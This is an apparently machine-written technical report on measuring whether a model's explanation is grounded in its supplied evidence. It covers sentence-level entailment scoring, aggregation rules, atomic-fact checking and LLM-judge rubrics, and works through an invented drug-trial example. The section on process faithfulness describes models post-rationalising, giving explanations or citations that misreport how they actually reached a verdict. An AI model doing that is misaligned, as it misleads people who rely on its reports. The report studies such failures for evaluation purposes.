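# Measuring whether a model's reasoning is grounded in supplied evidence: sentence-level entailment scores and LLM-judge groundedness ratings

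## What it means for reasoning to be grounded in evidence

A language model's explanation is grounded when the evidence supplied to the model supports what the explanation says. Groundedness matters when people give a model a document and ask for a judgement on it. A fact-checker might ask whether a report supports a politician's claim, or a pharmacist might ask whether a drug trial covers a certain group of patients. The model returns a conclusion and some reasons, and the reader wants to know whether the document supports those reasons.

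People can check whether an explanation is grounded in a document by reading both, but much more slowly than models write, so researchers have built automatic measures. Entailment scores come from a classifier that judges whether each sentence of the explanation follows from the document. For groundedness ratings, a second large language model grades the explanation against a written rubric.

In this report, the *source*, or supplied evidence, is the text the model is given to reason from. The *verdict* is the model's stated conclusion, such as "supported", "refuted" or "not mentioned". The *explanation* is the set of sentences the model offers to justify that verdict, including any visible reasoning trace (the step-by-step working that many models write out before they answer).

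### A drug trial

Take an invented source of three sentences:

> The trial enrolled 240 adults, 120 per group. Twelve people on the drug relapsed, compared with 24 on placebo. No one over 75 took part.

The claim under test is "The drug halves relapses in people over 75." A model reads both and writes a five-sentence explanation.

| | Sentence | Kind of sentence |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | "The trial enrolled 240 adults." | Restatement |
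| S2 | "One in ten people on the drug relapsed, against one in five on placebo." | Combination of two source sentences |
| S3 | "The trial included no one over 75." | Deciding evidence |
| S4 | "Older people often clear drugs more slowly." | Outside knowledge |
| S5 | "The trial therefore does not support the claim." | Verdict |

The correct verdict is "not mentioned" because the trial included nobody over 75. Relapses halved in the trial as a whole, but that result doesn't establish the drug's effect in that age group. "Refuted" would also be wrong because no result in the source shows the drug failing in older people.

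S2 is not stated in the source, so a reader has to check it by dividing the relapse counts in one sentence by the group size in another. S3 is nearly copied from the source, but the verdict depends on it because it supplies the reason for S5. S4 is reasonable pharmacology, but nothing in the source corresponds to it. S5 describes how the source bears on the claim, although the claim is not mentioned in the source.

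### How much inference counts as support

Nobody disputes a restatement. Disagreement starts with sentences like S2 and S4, where the reader has to add something.

*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) is a benchmark of reasoning traces that human annotators checked step by step against source passages. A step passes if each claim it introduces is either directly supported by the source or can be validly deduced from the source alone, for instance by combining facts across passages or applying a rule the source contains. A step fails if it contradicts the source, invents something, or introduces a claim the source does not support.

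*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) draws finer distinctions. It labels 2,044 sentences from 412 model-written summaries and defines the labels in logical notation, where *D* is the source, *E* is knowledge of the world outside the source, *s* is the sentence, and ⊨ means "logically implies".

| Label | Condition | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | *D* ⊨ *s*, and everything in *s* has an equivalent in *D* | 61% |
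| Implicitly supported | *D* ⊨ *s*, but part of *s* has no stated equivalent | 13% |
| Dependent on outside knowledge | *D* does not imply *s*, but *D* and *E* together do | 9% |
| Fabricated | *D* and *E* together do not imply *s*, and *D* does not contradict it | 12% |
| Contradicting | *D* ⊨ not-*s* | about 3% |

The few remaining sentences either were ambiguous or had no factual content. Knowledge of the language is not part of *E*, but using it does not count as going outside the source. For example, a reader may use the fact that "physician" means "doctor".

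Groundedness is hard to judge when a claim depends on outside knowledge. Ding and colleagues describe a golf article that calls Jack Nicklaus the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963, and a summary that says he won the Masters Tournament. A golf fan would know that the jacket goes to the Masters winner and read the summary as a paraphrase, but other readers would have to look that up. Earlier benchmarks made annotators label such sentences supported or unsupported without specifying how much background knowledge they could use.

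Some rubrics are looser than either of these. *When to Remember, When to Abstain* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, accepts any inference an ordinary reader would draw from several independent signals. If a user keeps asking about trail maps, boots and mountain huts, an agent could record that the user likes hiking, even though the messages neither state nor strictly imply it. A single weak signal or mere plausibility is not enough. Two tools that measure "groundedness" can therefore give the same sentence different scores, and both scores can be correct under the tools' own definitions.

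Task instructions can narrow the gap. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark of 1,719 prompts with documents of up to 32,000 tokens (word-pieces), pairs each request with an instruction such as to answer only from the information in the context. Under that instruction, S4 is not allowed even though it is true. The benchmark also contains little that resembles S2, because its prompt writers were told to avoid requests that need mathematical or logical reasoning, as its successor *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports.

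### The "according to the source" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin et al., 2023) sets out the most widely used definition of support, in a framework called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement is supported if a generic hearer would agree with it once "According to the source" is placed in front. A hearer would readily agree with "According to the source, no one over 75 took part", but not with "According to the source, older people often clear drugs more slowly". The added phrase makes the second statement's failure easy to notice, which the bare question "is this supported?" may not.

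Annotators judge a sentence by what it means in its context. Before comparing a step such as "It fell by half" with the source, they must replace "it" with what the word refers to, so that the statement stands alone.

The frame assumes a generic hearer, but Ding and colleagues object that real annotators differ in culture and expertise. In their green jacket example, whether "according to the source, Nicklaus won the Masters" sounds right depends on who is listening. The objection seems fair. The frame is still usable for most sentences, but it is unreliable for the about one in eleven that need outside knowledge.

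### Truth in the world

A grounded sentence can be false. Suppose a source misprints the boiling point of water at sea level as 90 °C. An explanation that repeats the figure is grounded in the source but wrong. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) likewise note in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that a wrong answer can have a correct citation if the cited document is wrong.

Ungrounded text can also be true, as S4 shows, though how often it is true varies widely between studies. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) found that over 90% of the material summarisation systems had added without any basis in the document was erroneous. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual!*, reported that much of the content not inferable from the source was consistent with world knowledge. In Ding and colleagues' data, annotators who consulted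 outside references judged roughly two in five of the sentences that the source neither implied nor contradicted to be true. These studies used different systems and texts, so their figures do not show a trend, but they do rule out treating a low groundedness score as a sign of falsehood.

### Correctness of the verdict

A model can also reach the right answer through an ungrounded explanation. Pham and colleagues describe a question about the main international airport in the city where the footballer Daniel Majstorovic's team has its headquarters. The passages mention a club, IF Brommapojkarna, and describe another club as its Stockholm rival. The model correctly answered Stockholm Arlanda, but it filled a gap in the evidence with true facts from memory that the passages don't contain, namely that Bromma is a district of Stockholm and that Malmö FF plays in Malmö.

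This was no freak. In the GRACE test set, 49.5% of the traces with at least one unfaithful step still arrived at the correct answer. (Pham and colleagues picked those traces because automatic judges had disagreed about them, so the figure describes hard cases rather than everyday output.)

A response can stay within its evidence and still be incorrect, and this is probably common. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question-answering agents for businesses, gives the example of a response that says information is missing and leaves an answerable question unanswered. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) describes an answer that is wrong because it omits some of the items the question asks for, even though every claim in it is supported.

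### Process faithfulness

The most harmful mistake is to confuse groundedness with *process faithfulness*. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard account, in which an explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process that produced the model's verdict. Faithfulness is separate from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation.

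In the drug trial example, suppose that S4 led to the verdict. The model leaned towards "no" because of a general association between age and drug clearance, and added S3 afterwards because it made a good reason. S3 is still grounded, since the source supports it word for word, but the explanation as a whole misreports how the model reached its verdict.

Wallat and colleagues give an even simpler example. A model asked for the capital of Germany answers Berlin and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have drawn on *parametric knowledge*, the information it absorbed in training, and then found a document to match, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The output, including the citation, is identical in both cases, so any measure that takes only the source and the written explanation as input must give them the same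 score.

A reasoning step can also be process-faithful but ungrounded. For example, the output might accurately show that the model relied on an imperfectly recalled fact that contradicts the source.

Anyone with the source and the explanation can assess groundedness without access to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human readers cannot judge process faithfulness at all, because if they understood the model's reasoning they would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore test it by experiment, usually by changing the input or the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Even these experiments may be inadequate. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that such tests measure only whether a model's outputs agree with one another.

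"Faithfulness" means agreement with the source in most work on summarisation, but in most work on reasoning traces it means agreement with the model's inner workings. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting traces that misreport the model's decision process, uses the second meaning. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) complain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* that researchers confuse the two. A "faithfulness score" may measure either, so readers need to check the paper's method to find out which.

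### Entailment, neutral, contradiction

Many methods for checking whether a source supports a claim come from an older task, *natural language inference* (NLI). An NLI system takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and assigns one of three labels. *Entailment* means the hypothesis follows from the premise, *contradiction* means the premise rules it out, and *neutral* means neither. When the source is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis, these labels correspond to "supported", "refuted" and "not mentioned".

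*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the dataset of 570,152 sentence pairs that made NLI practical for neural networks. Crowd workers read a photo's caption and wrote three new ones: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, a caption about puppies chasing a stick is neutral, and one about pets sitting on a couch is a contradiction.

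The instructions told workers to use the caption and "what you know about the world", so entailment here allows some outside knowledge that a strict reading of groundedness excludes. Contradiction also depends on the assumption that both texts describe the same thing. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two statements, that a boat sank in the Pacific and that a boat sank in the Atlantic, which conflict only if they are about the same boat. They could make this assumption because their captions always described a single scene, but when an explanation cites two trials, its statements may not be about the same one.

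### The statistics

A *verifier* is any automatic method for deciding whether a source supports a claim, such as an NLI model or a large language model acting as judge. Researchers test a verifier by comparing its decisions with human labels.

- **Support recall** is the share of truly supported claims that the verifier accepts.
- **Specificity** is the share of truly unsupported claims that it rejects. Papers that treat unsupported text as the thing to detect often report this same number as "hallucination recall".
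- **Balanced accuracy** is the average of support recall and specificity.
- **ROC-AUC** is the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one, with ties counting half.
- **Cohen's kappa** is the agreement between two raters after a correction for the agreement that chance alone would produce.

Balanced accuracy corrects for the fact that supported sentences usually outnumber the rest. In Ding and colleagues' data, 74% of sentences were supported and 15% were fabricated or contradicting. With the unclear sentences excluded, a verifier that accepts every sentence is right 83% of the time. Its support recall is 100% and its specificity is zero, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

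ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no cut-off between "accept" and "reject". A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. It is useful for comparing verifiers but less useful to someone about to deploy one, because a verifier can rank claims very well and still perform badly at the cut-off its users have chosen.

Kappa is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two annotators each call 80% of sentences supported, and their labels agree on 90% of all the sentences. Chance would give 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% agreement, so kappa is 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69. The GRACE annotators reached a kappa of 0.82 on whether a step was faithful to its source. Bowman and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, a related statistic for larger groups of raters, and got 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for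 entailment and 0.60 for neutral, the label that covers sentences like S4.

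## How sentence-level entailment scores work

An NLI model compares two short texts. A source can run to several pages and an explanation to a dozen sentences, so an entailment score needs a procedure for cutting up both texts, comparing the pieces and combining the results. The usual one has six steps:

1. Split the explanation into sentences.
2. Replace pronouns and other references so that each sentence makes sense alone.
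3. Cut the source into premises, often single sentences.
4. Run the NLI model on every pair of premise and explanation sentence.
5. For each explanation sentence, keep the highest entailment probability that any premise gives it.
6. Combine these probabilities into one score.

Researchers developed the procedure to check summaries of news articles. Several of its weaknesses come from applying it to explanations, which have to do more than summarise.

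### Cutting up the texts

Early attempts skipped most of these steps. Researchers gave an NLI model the whole article as premise and the whole summary as hypothesis, and the results were barely better than guessing. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, blamed a mismatch in length, since NLI models learn mostly from pairs of single sentences. Their example is a four-sentence document with a three-sentence summary, and nothing in the document supports the summary's last sentence. Given both texts whole, the model put the probability of entailment at 0.91. Given one pair of sentences at a time, it produced these probabilities:

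| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The highest values in the three columns are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the unsupported sentence now stands out.

How much splitting texts into sentences helps depends on the NLI model. Laban and colleagues tested one trained on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs from many genres. Its balanced accuracy on their benchmark rose from 56% with whole texts to 70% with sentence pairs. A second model, also trained on VitaminC, a dataset built from Wikipedia revisions, scored 72% either way. So splitting partly compensates for some models' poor performance on long inputs. Both models did poorly when the premise was a single sentence and the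 hypothesis was a whole summary, because one sentence rarely entails everything in a summary.

Pronouns in either the claim or the source sentence can make entailment hard to judge. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of the claim "John Smith was the CEO of Company X" and the source sentence "He served as its CEO from 2006-2010". The source sentence supports the claim only if "he" is Smith and "its" refers to Company X, which an NLI model can't determine from that sentence alone.

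*MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a family of small verifiers, reports a test of whether rewriting sentences to remove such references improves accuracy. GPT-4 rewrote claims to stand alone, changing between 11% and 57% of them, depending on the dataset. No verifier's average accuracy rose, and some fell by about a point. The likely reason is that the claim and the source usually discuss the same people and events, so a verifier can infer what "he" means. This is probably harder in a long reasoning trace, where "this" may refer to something six steps back. *MiniCheck* still recommends the rewriting step in general.

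### Combining the probabilities

*E*ᵢⱼ is the probability that premise *i* entails explanation sentence *j*. The score of sentence *j* is the highest of these probabilities across all premises, *p*ⱼ = maxᵢ *E*ᵢⱼ. An explanation of *N* sentences has *N* scores, and there are three common ways to combine them.

| Aggregation | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ) / *N* | Average support per sentence |
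| Minimum | min(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ) | Support for the weakest sentence |
| Share above threshold *t* | (number of sentences with *p*ⱼ > *t*) / *N* | Fraction of sentences that pass |

The zero-shot version of SummaC, which needs no training beyond that of the NLI model, takes the mean of the sentence scores. The example summary scores (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67, and without its third sentence it would score 0.985.

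Taking the maximum in each column discards every other number in it, so one freakishly high probability can rescue an unsupported sentence. The convolutional version of SummaC uses the whole column instead. It sorts the probabilities into *H* equal bins and counts how many fall into each. With five bins, the first column above (0.02, 0.98, 0.43, 0.00) becomes the counts 2, 0, 1, 0, 1. If *h*ⱼᵦ is the count in bin *b* for sentence *j*, the sentence's score is a weighted sum:

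*s*ⱼ = *w*₁*h*ⱼ₁ + *w*₂*h*ⱼ₂ + … + *w*ₕ*h*ⱼₕ

The score for the whole summary is the mean of the *s*ⱼ. The weights are the same for every sentence. Laban and colleagues learned them from 10,000 artificially generated consistent and inconsistent summaries, using 50 bins. This version was about two points more accurate than the zero-shot one, but a low score can no longer be traced to one document sentence.

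The choice between mean and minimum is harder. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of methods for checking consistency, warns that averaging can give a high score to a text that is right except for a small part. The minimum would catch the bad part but would also reject more good texts. Suppose a verifier wrongly gives a low score to one supported sentence in twenty. If its mistakes are independent, a fully grounded explanation of ten sentences has a 40% chance of receiving at least one low score, and the lowest score becomes the score for the whole explanation. When Laban and colleagues replaced the mean with the minimum, balanced accuracy fell from 72% to 69%.

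### Scoring the drug-trial explanation

The probabilities below are invented, but an NLI model could plausibly produce similar ones with the three sentences of the drug-trial source as premises.

| | Sentence | Best entailment probability | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | "The trial enrolled 240 adults." | 0.98 | Nearly copied from the source |
| S2 | "One in ten people on the drug relapsed, against one in five on placebo." | 0.40 | Evidence split across two premises |
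| S3 | "The trial included no one over 75." | 0.96 | Restates the source |
| S4 | "Older people often clear drugs more slowly." | 0.03 | Outside knowledge |
| S5 | "The trial therefore does not support the claim." | 0.10 | Inference that no source sentence states |

The mean score is 0.49, the minimum is 0.03, and the share of sentences above 0.5 is 0.4. All three are low for an explanation that reaches the right verdict for the right reason. Only one of the three low-scoring sentences, S4, goes beyond the source.

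Splitting the source into single sentences makes S2 harder to verify. The group sizes are in the first source sentence and the relapse counts are in the second, so no single premise contains both. Two-sentence premises would keep them together here, but only because of where the blocks happen to start. SummaC's two-sentence blocks do not overlap, so one extra sentence at the start of the source would put the two facts in different blocks. Even if one premise contained both facts, the model would still have to divide 12 by 120.

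The low score for S4 is correct under a strict definition of groundedness, but it doesn't show whether the source contradicts S4 or just doesn't mention it. A fabricated side effect or a contradiction of the source would score about the same, because the entailment probability is low whenever the model assigns a high probability to either neutral or contradiction.

S5 mentions "the claim", which appears nowhere in the source, so step 2 has to expand it into something like "The trial does not support the claim that the drug halves relapses in people over 75." Even then, no sentence in the source covers what the trial fails to support. A reader infers it from the absence of anyone over 75.

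An evaluator might reasonably leave out the verdict sentence, which raises the mean from 0.49 to 0.59 even though the scored text no longer includes the explanation's conclusion. Adding three more sentences copied from the source, at 0.98 each, would raise the original mean to 0.68. The minimum would stay at 0.03 in both cases, since S4 sets it. Two evaluators could therefore report very different entailment scores for this explanation while agreeing about every sentence, so a reader needs to know the aggregation rule and which sentences were scored.

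### Longer premises and harder training data

Later systems gave the NLI model more of the source at once. The model in *TRUE* takes the whole source as the premise and the whole generated text as the hypothesis, and the single entailment probability it outputs is the score. It is based on T5, a Google language model, and has 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). It was trained on ANLI, a collection of examples that earlier NLI models had misclassified.

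In principle, this removes the aggregation problem, since one false detail should stop the whole text from being entailed. In practice, the model can miss the detail. For example, one source describes "philately" as the English version of a French word, but the generated text calls it a French word. The T5 model and the other two leading methods in the comparison all got this wrong. All three were also less accurate when the source was longer than about 200 words.

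AlignScore (2023) is a compromise between comparing sentence pairs and comparing whole texts. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an extension of SummaC that works on larger chunks of text and learns from several tasks related to NLI. It has 355 million parameters and was trained on 4.7 million examples. A passage-sized premise would probably contain both halves of the evidence for S2.

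A model must also be able to combine the halves, and ordinary NLI data provides little training in this. *MiniCheck* illustrates the difficulty with an interview about airlines. The claim is that some airlines say weather and labour problems are beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The expert in the interview accepts the excuse about weather and rejects the one about labour. The claim is therefore partly wrong, but to detect this a verifier has to separate its assertions and check each against several remarks.

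So MiniCheck's developers had GPT-4 manufacture the practice examples. Their first method starts from a claim and works towards a document:

1. A language model breaks a human-written claim into short facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the fact only in combination. For "one in ten people on the drug relapsed", they might be "120 people took the drug" and "twelve of them relapsed".
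3. GPT-4 writes a document that contains all these sentences without stating the conclusions. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another document with one sentence of a pair missing. If a check confirms that the remaining information no longer supports the fact, this document becomes an unsupported example.

The model is thus given the same claim with two very similar documents and opposite labels, so it can't succeed by matching words. In the second method, which uses real documents, GPT-4 summarises a passage in one sentence, and the developers delete the passage's sentences one at a time and relabel the summary after each deletion.

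The two methods yielded only 14,000 examples. Training on these and 21,000 examples from ANLI produced a 770-million-parameter model that nearly matched GPT-4's accuracy at the time, at less than 1/400 of the cost. The model estimates the probability that a claim is supported and accepts the claim if that probability is above 0.5. *MiniCheck* reports that most verifiers' scores are near 0 or 1, so the exact cut-off matters little for most sentences, though it would matter for a sentence like S2.

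MiniCheck still relies on the assumption that one document is enough to support a claim. Given several documents, it takes the highest of their scores, as SummaC does with sentences. Metropolitansky and Larson give an example where this rule fails, the claim that a company bought two startups in 2020 as part of a move into healthcare. The first purchase is in one document, the second in another, and the healthcare strategy in a third. Each document supports only part of the claim, so a correct verifier gives three low scores, and the highest is still low.

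### Checking claims instead of sentences

A sentence can also be too large a unit to score with one label. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that sentences in biographies by the original ChatGPT contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% mixed supported and unsupported information. A single label for such a sentence either misses the unsupported information or rejects the supported information along with it.

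FActScore therefore breaks a text into *atomic facts*, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and reports the share that a knowledge source supports. If *A* is the set of atomic facts in a response, the response's score is

*f* = (number of facts in *A* that the source supports) / |*A*|

and a model's score is the average of *f* over the prompts it answers. Min and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia, using a language model that answered "True" or "False" for each fact, but the formula works equally well with an NLI model. It is the share-above-threshold rule from earlier with a smaller unit.

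The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether a fact has support, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, repeats these assumptions. The assumption that every fact matters equally fits explanations badly. In the drug trial, S3 decides the verdict and S1 barely matters, yet both count equally toward the score.

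FActScore also does not measure what a response leaves out. Min and colleagues show a biography of Mary I of England that scores well but omits how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. They recommend reporting the number of facts and the refusal rate alongside the score, because a model can improve its score by writing less.

Decomposition has a less clear effect on a verifier's accuracy. *MiniCheck* tested it by counting a claim as supported only if all its facts were. Average accuracy changed by between –3.3 and +1.2 points depending on the verifier, while the number of checks rose two- to fourfold. Tamber and colleagues compared checking separate claims with checking whole summaries, which is a bigger change. The larger version of AlignScore gained about seven points of balanced accuracy from checking claims, but Bespoke-MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter successor to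 MiniCheck, lost about two. Decomposition seems to help most when a verifier cannot handle compound text itself.

Decomposition helps when a sentence makes several claims, but it would do little for S2 because each of its claims depends on more than one source sentence. After the split, "one in ten people on the drug relapsed" and "one in five people on placebo relapsed" would each still need a count from one source sentence and a group size from another.

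### From summaries to reasoning

A summary can be good without adding anything to its source, but an explanation has to draw a conclusion, so it will usually contain sentences like S5. Researchers who applied NLI to explanations instead of summaries had to decide what to use as the premise.

Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, turned the comparison round. They worked with 11,832 health claims that came with journalists' explanations. Their premise is a sentence of the explanation and their hypothesis is the claim. They define three properties:

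- **Strong global coherence**: every sentence of the explanation entails the claim.
- **Weak global coherence**: no sentence of the explanation contradicts the claim.
- **Local coherence**: no two sentences of the explanation contradict each other.

An explanation that rightly rebuts a false claim would fail the second test, so they count those contradictions as neutral.

All three tests measure whether an explanation is coherent without comparing it to the source, so an entirely invented explanation could pass them. The first test is also far too strict. Any correct explanation of a "not mentioned" verdict, including the drug-trial one, fails it because none of the explanation's sentences should entail the claim. Even when the claim is true, one sentence of background is enough to make the explanation fail.

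Kotonya and Toni saw this in their results. Human annotators reviewed 25 examples and found strong coherence in 77% of the journalists' explanations, while three NLI models found it in between 1% and 9% of the full test set. The human and NLI results were closer for the two weaker properties. They judged NLI a reasonable substitute for human annotators on those properties, but wanted a larger human study to confirm this.

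The result also depends on the NLI model. *Tell Me Why* (2024) applied the same three tests to explanations written by large language models. In one set, written by Vicuna-13B, 7% of the explanations were locally coherent according to one NLI model and 44% according to another.

*ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) scores each reasoning step against the source. Its main grounding score uses cosine similarity rather than NLI. It represents each reasoning step *h* and each source sentence *s* as a list of numbers, or *embedding*, and takes the cosine of the angle between them. A step's alignment is (1 + max cos(*h*, *s*)) / 2, where the maximum is over source sentences, and the score is the mean alignment over all steps. A step whose highest cosine is zero still gets 0.5, so a middling score indicates less grounding than it seems to.

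ROSCOE uses NLI only to find contradictions. Its source-consistency score is one minus the highest probability that any step contradicts any source sentence, and a similar score compares the steps with one another. The source-consistency score therefore measures whether the source rules out a step, not whether it supports one. This suits reasoning better in one respect, since S5 contradicts nothing and passes. But S4 also passes, and so would an invented side effect that the source doesn't mention.

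Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *ReCEval*, tried to test the inference itself. They split each step into premise units and a conclusion unit. In the step "Gravity causes orbits, so gravity causes the moon to orbit earth", the first clause is the premise and the second is the conclusion. They then compute two scores:

- **Within the step**: the probability that the step's premise units entail its conclusion.
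- **Across steps**: one minus the highest probability that the source or any earlier conclusion contradicts this conclusion.

For each score, the chain gets the lowest value among its steps, on the view that a chain of reasoning is only as good as its worst step. Because people often leave premises unstated, Prasad and colleagues also offer a looser version of the first score, which measures how much the premises help a language model predict the conclusion.

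This finally evaluates S5 fairly. If the explanation said "The trial included no one over 75, so it does not support the claim", the first score would test whether the second half follows from the first, but not whether the first half matches the source. Suppose the step were "The drug is banned for people over 75, so the trial does not support the claim about them." The premise is invented, but the source does not contradict the conclusion, and an NLI model might well accept the inference. The step could then score highly on both measures without being grounded.

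Prasad and colleagues compared the methods by planting errors in correct reasoning chains, using a correlation that reaches 1 when a score perfectly separates bad chains from good ones. On inserted negations, ROSCOE's contradiction scores reached 0.82 and its alignment scores 0.40. On made-up content, the contradiction scores reached only 0.20 and the alignment scores 0.62. This difference makes sense because a negation barely changes the topic of a sentence, and made-up content often contradicts nothing. ReCEval's correctness scores reached 0.88 on negations and 0.89 on made-up content. Planted errors are evidently easier to find than natural ones, since on chains that models had actually written, ReCEval's best correlation with human ratings of overall quality was 0.36 for school mathematics and 0.22 for questions about a paragraph.

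### The verifiers in use in 2026

Current work still uses the older procedure, with newer components. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting unsupported output, uses an NLI model based on DeBERTa-v3-large, a text-classification network from 2021. A large language model extracts the claims, a similarity search picks one evidence passage for each, and the final score is one minus the mean entailment probability. Picking the passage first requires one NLI run per claim instead of one per claim-passage pair, but if the search picks the wrong passage, a supported claim gets a low entailment probability.

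*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses the same kind of model, with 435 million parameters. It scores each claim as the highest entailment probability minus the highest contradiction probability over all chunks of the source. This addresses the weakness seen with S4, because a claim that the source never mentions scores near 0, while one that the source contradicts scores near –1. However, a claim can also score near 0 when one chunk entails it and another contradicts it.

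Other systems use a small NLI model to save money. The pipeline in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) accepts the NLI model's answer only when its confidence exceeds 0.99 and sends everything else to a large language model. In a sample of 659 claims from FEVER, a dataset of claims about Wikipedia articles, about 40% needed only the NLI model. Its answers were right 98% of the time when its confidence was above 0.99 but only about 68% of the time when it was between 0.90 and 0.95, so an entailment probability of 0.92 doesn't mean a 92% chance of being right.

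The other group builds on MiniCheck. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) uses Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B to check subclaims, and accepts a claim only if all of its subclaims pass. *FISCAL* (2025) retrained a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck on synthetic financial claims, which raised its accuracy from 72% to 87% on similar claims and from 69% to 76% on an outside financial dataset. Gains this large suggest that a general-purpose verifier may be a poor choice for specialised documents.

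Newer models have overtaken these on LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark of human-labelled claims and documents released with MiniCheck. *GauntletScore* (2026) lists the top five as Jev (Type-Safe), Clef (Cloudflare), Decider (Perplexity), d1-ultra (Liquid AI) and Nimble (Bespoke Labs).

Some small verifiers now do more than output a probability. The models in *ThinknCheck* (2026) write out their reasoning about a claim before they label it, which makes them close to LLM judges. *ThinknCheck* also introduces a test set, built from school mathematics problems, to see whether verifiers can handle the kind of arithmetic that S2 requires.

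## How LLM judges rate groundedness

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that is given a definition of support in its prompt, whereas an NLI model learns what counts as support from labelled examples. An evaluator can therefore change the judge's definition by editing the prompt.

The prompt contains the source, the explanation, a rubric and a format for the answer. Many prompts also include the user's request or the claim under test, which a judge needs to rate a sentence like S5, "The trial therefore does not support the claim." A few add examples with human labels, including the prompt for FaithJudge, the judge in Tamber and colleagues' study. The judge typically writes some analysis and then a grade, which may be a number, a yes or no, or a label for each sentence or claim.

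### Rating the whole explanation from 1 to 5

In *Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) wrote a rubric for grading model-written reasoning from supplied evidence. GPT-3.5 Turbo explained verdicts on political claims that each depended on several pieces of evidence, and GPT-4 Turbo graded the explanations.

The rubric has one criterion, faithfulness, which means factual agreement between the explanation and the evidence. A good explanation reflects the evidence and its context accurately, and neither distorts it nor leaves out anything crucial. The judge follows three steps:

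1. Read the explanation and the evidence carefully.
2. Compare them to see how well the explanation conveys the facts, the context and the conclusions that follow from the evidence.
3. Assess accuracy and completeness, and give a score from 1 to 5.

A sentence-level version has the same criterion and scale, but the judge rates one sentence of the explanation at a time against all the evidence. Both versions can include a list of nine error types. Six cover misstated or invented entities, events and descriptions, and the other three are faulty reasoning, overgeneralisation and irrelevant evidence.

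This rubric covers more than groundedness. An explanation can also lose marks for omitting something or for including an irrelevant sentence, even one that the evidence fully supports. Kim and colleagues' example of irrelevant evidence is a statement from the source that the comedian Jeff Foxworthy is famous for his "You might be a redneck if" jokes. A score of 3 could therefore mean that the explanation contains something made up, omits something or includes something irrelevant.

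The judge rated the explanations much higher than people did. Its average scores ranged from 4.70 to 4.99 out of 5 across four ways of generating explanations and four versions of the rubric. Human annotators who checked 20 examples for each type of error found only 5% to 30% of the explanations faithful, depending on how GPT-3.5 Turbo had generated them. Part of this gap comes from the scales, since annotators counted an explanation as unfaithful if it had one small error, but the same error might reasonably lower its score from the judge by one point.

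The judge also got the order wrong, which the scales don't explain. Annotators found the most errors (42) in explanations the model wrote after reasoning step by step, and 25 in those it wrote directly. But the judge preferred the step-by-step explanations under three of the four versions of the rubric.

Kim and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

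| | Without the error list | With the error list |
|---|---|---|
| Whole explanation | 0.008 | 0.128 |
| Sentence by sentence | 0.105 | 0.150 |

Smaller units and a list of errors both seem to help, but all four values are close to zero, and with so few human ratings the differences could be due to chance. The comparison also put the judge at a slight disadvantage, because annotators saw the claim and the verdict, while the judge's prompt contained only the evidence and the explanation. GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, and a newer judge might do better with the same rubric.

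### FACTS Grounding

The FACTS Grounding benchmark uses a yes-or-no decision instead of the five-point scale. A response counts as accurate only if the prompt supports every claim in it, apart from sentences that need no support, such as greetings. One unsupported claim makes the whole response inaccurate, as under the minimum rule from the previous section.

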